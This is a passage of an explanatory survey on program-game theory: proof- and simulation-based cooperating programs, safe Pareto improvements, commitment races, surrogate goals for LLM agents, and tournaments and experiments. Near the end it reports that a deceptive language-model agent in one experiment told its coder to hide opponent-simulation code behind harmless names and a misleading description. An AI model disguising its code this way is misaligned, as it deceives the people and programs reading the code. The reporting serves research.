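All the simulations stop at the same point in the list, so the process always ends. The referee's program can also identify which worker defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates. With a small ε, the expected running time is infinite if the programs repeat them all, but finite if they store and reuse the results.

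With a shared list, the programs can use strategies that depend on the full history, such as grim trigger. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting with any number of players. If ε is small enough, the players can get any average payoffs they could reach by coordinating, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, these programs don't need matching texts.

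The programs need to agree on which list to use, how to read it, and the value of ε. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish, but their play would no longer correspond to a repeated game. The programs also have to punish players who base their moves on private random numbers, and other programs have to recognise this punishment as legitimate.

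### Without shared random numbers

Without a shared list, each program can generate a private one and use it for all its simulations. But the programs then simulate different histories. Rose's program might punish Alice because she defects in its simulation, while Bill's does nothing because everyone cooperates in its simulation.

This doesn't prevent cooperation in the cap game. Cooper and colleagues prove that a folk theorem still holds if each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. The players can then get any payoffs that independent choices can produce, again provided each gets more than the others could hold them to. The game with the referee also meets this condition, and everyone can cooperate in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

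The difficulty arises when players have to punish someone together. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. Each defector takes 14 and the cooperators get nothing, but if all three defect, only the first two get 14. A pirate can instead hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects 75% of the time. It can do this so that each of the other two programs detects a defection at most 75% of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. The chance that both hire lawyers is therefore at most 56%, and the first pirate averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages at least 10.66, more than the 10 from cooperating.

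A program can sometimes do better by simulating its opponent more than once. Suppose Rose has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bill. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bill either returns $4 or keeps everything. If Rose's program runs Bill's once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, Bill's program can keep everything at random a quarter of the time. He then averages $2.25, instead of the $2 he would get by always returning $4. But if Rose's program runs his twice with different random numbers and requires both runs to return $4, he can't average more than $2. These runs don't start further simulations, because Bill's program doesn't need to simulate Rose's.

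Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, the pirates' programs can't fully cooperate in equilibrium if they learn about each other only by running each other, however many simulations they run. Tennenholtz's programs can, by comparing texts. Simulation therefore lets programs cooperate even when their wording differs, but it can't achieve every outcome that matching texts can.

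### Do simulators cooperate with provers?

If Rose submits a grounded FairBot and Bill submits a program that searches for proofs, they can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves this for DupocBot as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
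3. Therefore, if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. This implication follows directly from the grounded FairBot's code, so these two also cooperate, and the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

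The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this condition, so that an opponent only has to provably defect against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with the grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 5% and θ is above 95%, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.1 on average in the cap game, while the grounded FairBot gets 0.95.

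Any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium if θ is suitable and ε is small enough. The limit on ε is 2/3 for the payoffs Oesterheld uses (4, 3, 1 and 0) and 1/2 in the cap game. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four.

These results mostly ignore limits on computing, which could stop PrudentBot from cooperating. A grounded FairBot that simulates DupocBot also has to wait for DupocBot's search to finish. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it gets no answer. According to the post, this program can time out against a grounded FairBot, even though it would have cooperated given more time.

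### Simulation or proof?

Unlike DupocBots, grounded FairBots aren't fully unexploitable. A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot and increases the number of simulations:

| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | Grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

DupocBot gets 1 against DefectBot. The amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on ε, but it has to find a proof, which may be far harder than running a short program 99 times. But if each simulation requires running a large neural network, even 99 simulations may take a lot of computation.

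Filan suggests that these repeated simulations are wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a program could first analyse both programs' code, recognise the pattern, and pick the length of the chain at random without running each step. For two grounded FairBots, it could even determine that the result is always cooperation. This shortcut is a simple kind of proof, so it would be least useful against opponents whose code is hard to analyse.

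*A failed solution to open-source game theory* explores ways to avoid nested simulations. One idea is to run the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperate if the opponent does. But an opponent can recognise CooperateBot, cooperate in the test, and defect in the real game. Another idea is to replace every simulation of the tester in the opponent's code with "cooperate", then check whether the opponent could still defect. Two programs that use this method defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation to replace.

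Like FairBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. For example, Bill might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. In the cap game, Rose would gain 1 by defecting on CooperateBot if Bill had submitted it, but lose 2 if he had submitted the other program. So she should defect on it only if he is more than 2/3 likely to have submitted CooperateBot.

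Simulation has its clearest advantage over proof when the opponent is an opaque neural network. Bill might even let Rose's program run his network without showing her the code. But her program must run the same system that will act for Bill. Kovarik and colleagues note that for a language model, this system includes the prompt and the random sampling settings as well as the network.

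## Do program models help when players want different agreements?

In the cap game, programs that match texts, search for proofs or simulate each other can all reach the outcome that gives each player 2. It is the only efficient outcome that treats the players equally, so Rose and Bill have little reason to disagree. Many disputes have several good outcomes that the players rank differently. Game theorists call these bargaining problems, and programs can fail at them even when each can read the other's code.

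### Two programs that won't give way

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé describe two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. If these are Rose and Bill, they meet only if both assistants pick the same slot. Rose prefers slot 1, Bill prefers slot 2, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all:

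| | Bill picks slot 1 | Bill picks slot 2 | Bill picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Rose thinks Bill will submit one of two programs. With probability *p*, he submits one that gives way to "always slot 1" but holds out for slot 2 against every other program. Otherwise, he submits "always slot 2". Rose gets 3*p* on average if she submits "always slot 1", and 1 for certain if she submits "always slot 2". She should therefore insist on slot 1 if *p* is above 1/3. If Bill has similar beliefs about her, he insists on slot 2, and both get 0 because their beliefs were wrong, even though each chose the best program given those beliefs.

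Program models make the problem worse by adding more possible agreements. The original game has two efficient outcomes, slot 1 and slot 2. By the folk theorem for programs, every lottery between the two is also an equilibrium. As in the cap game, programs that cooperate only with programs whose text matches their own will fail to cooperate if their owners write them for different agreements.

An arbitrator could propose a fair coin toss, worth 2 to each. But Rose expects 3*p* from insisting, so she will refuse if *p* is above 2/3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither wants to toss a coin. They may also pretend to expect this in order to get better terms.

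Players can sometimes avoid the problem without code or an arbitrator by settling on a focal point, an option that stands out to both, such as an even split. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) acknowledge that some games have a focal equilibrium, but say that in many games it isn't clear which equilibrium to expect. Even when there is an obvious compromise, a player who is confident that the other will back down won't want it.

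### The race to commit

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by consequences will therefore want to commit as early as possible. Being early depends more on what an agent knows than on when it acts. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will give in, so each agent has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done. If both do this, they may commit themselves to a crash.

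*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Each could instead promise to back down if the other had already made an incompatible demand, but a rival who could see that promise would have a reason to demand more.

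Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to commitment races than people, because changing their code could make commitments both lasting and easy to believe. He doesn't say that disaster is likely, and he isn't certain that the problem is big. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent could escape such a race by committing before simulating its rival. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

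A simpler remedy is for both players to commit to a fair-split rule, which works if they choose the same one. Suppose Rose and Bill are dividing ten hours of computing time and get nothing if they can't agree. Every hour is worth the same to whoever can use it, but Bill can use at most five. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them five hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Rose gets 6⅔ hours and Bill gets 3⅓. If Rose commits to the second rule and Bill to the first, they demand 11⅔ hours in total. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, one using the Nash rule and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky, that end up at war because each has resolved to punish anyone who demands more than its own rule allows.

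In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one reader argued that smart agents with a decision theory in the same family as functional decision theory would solve this with a softer rule, accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable. If Bill insists on five hours and Rose thinks his fair share is 3⅓, she accepts slightly less than 2/3 of the time, so he would do better to ask for 3⅓. DiGiovanni replied that this works only if Bill knows about Rose's rule when he commits. If he committed earlier because he expected a different rule, they still end up in conflict about a third of the time.

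### Making the clash harmless

Another approach is to keep the players' demands the same but reduce the harm when they conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so raising an army is the dominant choice. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

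The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, but reward them as if a clash of demands still led to war. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Representatives' rewards without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
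| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same rewards with or without armies, so they should make the same demands. Neither country is then worse off, and both are better off if the representatives would have gone to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement. In the game's symmetric equilibrium with armies, each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out 1/16 of the time and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, it is 1. The countries can see that the change can't hurt them without knowing these probabilities or even agreeing about them.

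An ordinary disarmament treaty doesn't have this property. If the countries banned armies and rewarded the representatives according to the real payoffs, demanding the desert would become the dominant choice and each country would get 1. Aliceland would refuse the treaty if it expected Bobbesia to back down without one, since Aliceland would then get 2. Keeping the representatives afraid of a clash preserves each side's bargaining power.

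The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a dominated action, and that removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play any two games with the same payoff structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each country's instructions must be conditional on the other country giving matching ones. Otherwise, Aliceland could raise an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

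Programs can make instructions conditional in this way, but so can a treaty if someone enforces it. The new element is the content of the agreement, though that also has precedents. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, but cautions that the parallel is imperfect.

Sometimes one player can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource. Rose's robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so Bill's robot guards it, which slows both robots down. Rose can forbid her robot to steal and adjust its rewards so that it negotiates over the projects exactly as before. Bill's robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

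### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé apply the idea to program games but drop the assumption that players can't form beliefs about what will happen. Each player submits a default program and a proposal for what to do if the defaults clash. If both programs are willing to renegotiate and make the same proposal, they carry it out. Otherwise, they stick to their defaults. In the meeting example, both could propose slot 3 after a clash, so each would get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that a player never expects to lose by adding such a proposal, if the player is certain that other programs won't punish willingness to renegotiate.

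However, Rose might propose slot 1 after a clash while Bill proposes slot 2, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program. The programs then choose an efficient outcome that is in both sets. If players also don't expect punishment for adding certain compromises to their sets, each can get at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example.

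Rose can safely offer this much because Bill would also get 1 by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward him for holding out. If she offered a coin toss after every clash, Bill could insist on slot 2 and still expect at least 2. But the guarantee is only a minimum, half of what the coin toss would give each of them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that players with certain beliefs will do no better than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

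Renegotiation can also encourage riskier demands. Without it, Rose should insist on slot 1 only if *p* is above 1/3. If a clash leads to slot 3, insisting gives her 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is more than the 1 she gets by giving in if *p* is above zero. If she would otherwise have given in to Bill's "always slot 2", he now gets 1 instead of 3. Renegotiation is therefore a safe improvement only if it doesn't change what the players demand.

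DiGiovanni expects players to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands, but how to define this is an open question. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. It is unclear whether this should count as raising its demand. Readable code is useful here because it can show how a program would have treated a rival who refused, whereas a court would find it hard to establish what Bill would have demanded.

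DiGiovanni also describes a gap in the theory that Oesterheld had pointed out. A safe improvement makes players better off than some default, such as telling a representative to do their best, but it isn't guaranteed to be better than every other option. Aliceland might do better still by ordering its representative to demand the desert no matter what, and the theory needs to give Aliceland a reason not to.

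### Wider use and first tests

Aliceland and Bobbesia could replace war because they had a less harmful way to clash that they would not have used on their own. The drivers in Chicken can only dare or swerve, so the original method can't help them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution uses a token game, an idea from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). The players first commit to what they will really do after each possible result, then write their choices on paper.

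Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares 1/6 of the time and averages about 2.67. With a token game, they could proceed as follows:

1. They agree that both will really swerve, whatever they write down. This produces a total payoff of 6.
2. They make payments so that each ends up with what the written choices would have given them. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 over.
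3. They can't keep the 24, because that would make daring less costly and change what they write. Before playing, they therefore sell an outsider the right to whatever is left over, and share the proceeds.

A buyer who thinks both drivers will write "dare" 1/36 of the time should pay up to 2/3. At that price, each driver averages 3, the same as if both always swerved. Both drivers gain from any price above zero, whatever they expect each other to write. An arbitrator who imposed a fixed outcome couldn't guarantee that both would gain, since one driver might have expected to get 5. But the scheme requires enforceable payments and an outsider who can't influence the game.

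Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player to see how often safe improvements exist. Letting the players pay each other made such improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

Researchers have run a more practical test with language models, using a related idea called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Rose could give her AI agent an extra goal that she doesn't care about, such as keeping a worthless token intact, and have it respond to threats against the token as it would to threats against her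 caps. If threatening the token is slightly easier for Bill, he should threaten the token instead. He is just as likely to get his way, and if he carries out the threat, Rose loses nothing she values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares four ways of getting language models to do this, the simplest being instructions in the prompt. Additional training and a three-step procedure were about equally good at making models respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The agent must also ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it, or it might waste effort protecting the token. The experiments show how well a model can follow such a policy, but for the policy to work, a real blackmailer would also have to believe that the model follows it.

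Testing of the wider theory has barely begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial work on whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements, and says a shortage of researchers is holding back progress.

### When the conflict comes from secrets

People can also end up fighting because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose Rose and Bill are disputing $10, and fighting would cost each of them $2. Rose thinks Bill is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 10% chance. If he is strong, he expects $6 from fighting, so he won't settle for less. If he is weak, he expects to lose $1, so he would rather walk away with nothing.

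If Rose offers $6, Bill accepts either way and she keeps $4. If she offers nothing, she gets $10 when he is weak and an average of $0 when he is strong and fights, so she averages $5. She therefore offers nothing, and they fight half the time.

Both could do better if Bill got $8 when he is strong and nothing when he is weak. Rose would average $6, and Bill would gain $2 when he is strong. But Bill would also claim to be strong when he is weak. Evidence of his strength would solve this problem, but showing Rose his defences might also show her how to defeat them.

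DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, study programs that can conditionally reveal private information. For example, Bill's program could show its evidence only to a program that has committed to the $8 deal. If Rose's program hasn't, Bill's reveals nothing and fights. They prove a folk theorem based on this idea. They also have to prevent a circularity, since whether each program discloses can depend on whether the other does.

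The earlier folk theorem for players with private information covered only agreements in which nobody gains by lying. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction, which matters because sometimes every efficient agreement gives someone a reason to lie. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can happen even in a simple sale, when neither the buyer nor the seller knows what the item is worth to the other.

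An arbitrator could do the same job by inspecting Bill's evidence in confidence and announcing only how to divide the money. Both players would have to trust the arbitrator's judgement, and Bill would also have to trust the arbitrator to keep his secret. Conditional disclosure replaces this trust with readable programs, but Rose still learns the secret once she has committed to the deal. Either method needs evidence that Bill can't fake. He may be able to prove how strong he is, but not how much he wants the money, unless an AI agent acts for him and its code shows what it values.

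Even if Bill proves he is strong, they still have to agree on a division, because any share for him between $6 and $10 leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

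## How have code-reading strategies done in tournaments and experiments?

A theorem about program games can show that two well-designed programs will cooperate, but not how well either would do against other people's programs when there are bugs, time limits and wrong guesses about the competition. A handful of tournaments and experiments have tested this.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a program in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to run another. Every program played every other program once, received its opponent's source code, and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. The payoffs were the same as in the cap game. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected, so nobody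 had a reason to fail on purpose.

Twenty-one people entered. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 (38) and THE BLACK KNIGHT (36). All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time and the other two half the time. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, one point more than Sy's did.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, treats this result as proof that attempts to analyse the code failed badly. But each pair met only once, so the scores of programs that chose at random depended heavily on luck. When a forum reader later reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program averaged 35.0 and came third, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

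The new leaders' success was not good evidence for reading code either. An entrant called Quinn came first with an average of 37.1. Quinn's program cooperated only with the three entries that always cooperated, and it waited nine seconds before defecting against the rest, to try to make any opponent simulating it run out of time. The entrant selbram came second with 36.2. Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's simulated move if the opponent passed an extra check, but no opponent did, so the program always defected.

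Defection scored well because so few programs punished it. In the original run, selbram's program scored 34 points from 20 matches, so seven opponents cooperated with it and 13 did not. Some of the more ambitious entries didn't work. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs. Another cooperated with DefectBot and defected against a copy of itself, which its author noticed before the deadline but submitted it anyway.

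Programs didn't play themselves and each person could enter only once, so a CliqueBot would have had no copy to cooperate with. The tournament mostly tested how well people could program in an unfamiliar language and guess what the others would submit.

### Which programs survive selection?

Three of the 2013 entries reappear in a more controlled study. Duclaux and colleagues put them in a set of eight programs, worked out the result of every pairing, and looked for equilibria. CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot were also in the set. The other four programs test how the opponent treats someone else:

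| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| OBot (2013) | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| DBot (2013) | unless the opponent cooperates with DefectBot |
| EBot (2013) | if the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with EBot |

The study used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection, compared with 1 more in the cap game. This makes cooperation somewhat easier to sustain.

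The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in the second, both always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each player averages 1.5.

DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Each player submits it with probability at least 1/9, and no other program is in all of them. The reason is that CooperateBot and TitForTatBot are both open to exploitation. The table shows what DefectBot and OBot get against the three programs that cooperate with one another:

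| | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot gets** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **OBot gets** | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose Bill submits CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t*, and DupocBot otherwise. Rose gets 2 by submitting any of these three. She would get 3*c* from DefectBot, so she would switch to it if *c* were above 2/3. She would get 2*c* + 3*t* from OBot, so she would switch to it if that sum were above 2. Preventing both switches requires *c* + *t* to be at most 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. With the cap game's payoffs, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1/4. DupocBot can therefore protect a population in which most programs are easier to exploit.

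Duclaux and colleagues also simulated selection under the replicator dynamics, starting from random mixtures of the eight programs. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In some populations only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. The result held up fairly well when they changed the set of programs. All sampled populations reached full cooperation with seven or twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on the open question about proof length, and under the opposite answer 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

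These results are much better than what code-reading programs achieved in 2013. But the researchers chose the programs and determined each result by mathematical proof, so no program had to finish its search within ten seconds.

The set of programs also matters more for a tournament score than for an equilibrium. If each of the eight programs plays all eight, including a copy of itself, with the cap game's payoffs, DupocBot comes first with 17 points, TitForTatBot and OBot get 15 each, and DefectBot gets 12. But if six more people enter CooperateBot, DefectBot wins with 30 points to DupocBot's 29, because it gets 3 from each newcomer and DupocBot gets only 2. Under selection, DefectBot would lose this advantage as the programs it exploits became rarer, but in a single tournament they remain until the end.

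### Simulation in a game of known length

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, gave entrants a ready-made way to simulate their opponents, with time limits to stop endless loops. Eleven programs played matches of exactly 100 rounds. The lower scorers dropped out after each stage, and the organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

Two programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied for first place overall. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they and a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, reached the final, cooperated in every round, and shared the win. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

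In theory, cooperation should unravel from the last round backwards in a game of known length. Simulation offers a way out, because a program can punish a defection before it happens. One entrant described a simple rule that does this:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either round, or the simulation doesn't finish, defect.
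3. Otherwise, cooperate.

With the cap game's payoffs, an opponent that predictably plans to defect in round 99 or 100 gets at most 3 from the last three rounds. It would get 5 by defecting in round 98 and 6 by cooperating throughout. Two programs that follow this rule therefore cooperate in all 100 rounds and are in equilibrium. Repetition without code-reading doesn't produce this outcome, because tit-for-tat's opponent can always defect safely in the last round.

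The practical advantage was small, however. A version of tit-for-tat that never simulated its opponents had the second-highest average score in the first stage, though it never reached the final. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as the winning program, because few of the other entrants could be exploited. The most elaborate entry, Pip, had almost 500 dense lines of code for classifying opponents, but it never got past the first stage and always defected against its own copy.

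### Learning to play with visible code

Adrian Hutter's 2020 experiments replaced handwritten programs with learning agents that could predict each other's choices. Hutter reported that the agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they also took account of how their behaviour would change what the opponent learned. They had much more trouble in Chicken, where each tried to steer the other towards its own preferred outcome, and both sometimes ended up with the worst one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) is therefore too sweeping when it summarises the result as showing that transparent learners don't converge to cooperative equilibria.

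Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write and read programs. They first tested whether the models could understand strategies from their code. Given 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the researchers had removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84% when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. All the models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

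The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But Rose needs to know how Bill's program will treat hers, and this test made that question easy because the opponent was always the simplest program possible.

In the next experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could read its opponent's code during play. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's last program, and wrote new ones. This happened ten times in each run. The researchers gave each agent one of three goals:

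- A cooperative agent was to score as highly as it could without deceiving or harming its opponent.
- A deceptive agent was to score as highly as it could and could mislead its opponent, including through its code.
- A payoff-maximising agent was simply to score as highly as it could.

All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited them only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and rarely tried to exploit it.

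The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less after that. By the end, most agents had settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which responded to the opponent's moves rather than its code. Between rounds, the agents still read their opponents' code, and a judging model classed only about 10% of their later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. So when the game was repeated, the agents chose the simpler approach. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done in a one-shot game, where tit-for-tat has no earlier moves to copy.

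The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate selection among the three kinds of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mixture. They also ran the simulation for the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In this game, payoff-maximising agents always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, whereas a cooperative strategy for the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

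In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent worked out its opponent's rule for choosing coins and planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move. It then told the model writing the code to hide this by giving the functions harmless names and describing the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. This disguise might mislead a reader who relied on names and comments, but it would not affect a program that analysed what the code did.

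Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried to fix CliqueBot's dependence on exact wording. They asked two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 to separately write programs that would cooperate with opponents whose code was similar. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The similarity of their code may not explain this, though, because the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat players would have cooperated every time.

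### Strategies in plain English

A strategy doesn't have to be a program if a language model can read it. In Glass's tournament, each entry was a short document in ordinary English, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided what its rule implied for each opponent.

The game gives one player, the dictator, 60 units to share equally or keep. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by only 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles, and the two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy gets 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if neither does, 7.55 if only the other shares, and 3.43 if only it shares.

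Nine strategies entered, and each also played its own copy:

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | if the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | if the recipient is cooperative but doesn't share with everyone | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | if the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | if the recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
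| Anti-exploiter | if the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | if the recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | never | 40.43 |

The order at the top isn't very meaningful, because Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05 and changing one sharing decision would move a score by at least 0.68. The broader pattern is clearer, with Selfish last because only Generous shared with it, and Generous second to last because it shared with Selfish and received less from others. But seven of the nine strategies made sharing conditional on the recipient, so conditional cooperators could expect to meet many others like themselves.

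Two of the best strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, yet they still take from each other because they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with Generous because generosity to everyone supports defectors. Chivalry refuses to share with any strategy that would refuse to share with Generous. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixtures, about 80% ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator in equal shares and Generous almost gone. In the rest, both Chivalry and Generous survived.

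Mirror is roughly FairBot written in English. When two Mirrors meet, each should share if the other would, so the text is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Two FairBots cooperate in this situation because of Löb's theorem. The judging model simply chose sharing. Glass defends this choice by arguing that such a strategy follows the tradition of tit-for-tat and that its author presumably wanted cooperation. A less charitable judge could have decided from the same two documents that both players take.

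Two DupocBots can cooperate however they are worded, but rewording a CliqueBot can prevent others from recognising it. Glass describes proof-based cooperation as brittle for this second reason, which doesn't apply to DupocBots. DupocBots do have to find a proof, however. A judge can interpret almost any document without one, but it can get the answer wrong. Glass had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the same 81 pairings, and they agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 respectively. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether Intelligence counts as reciprocal.

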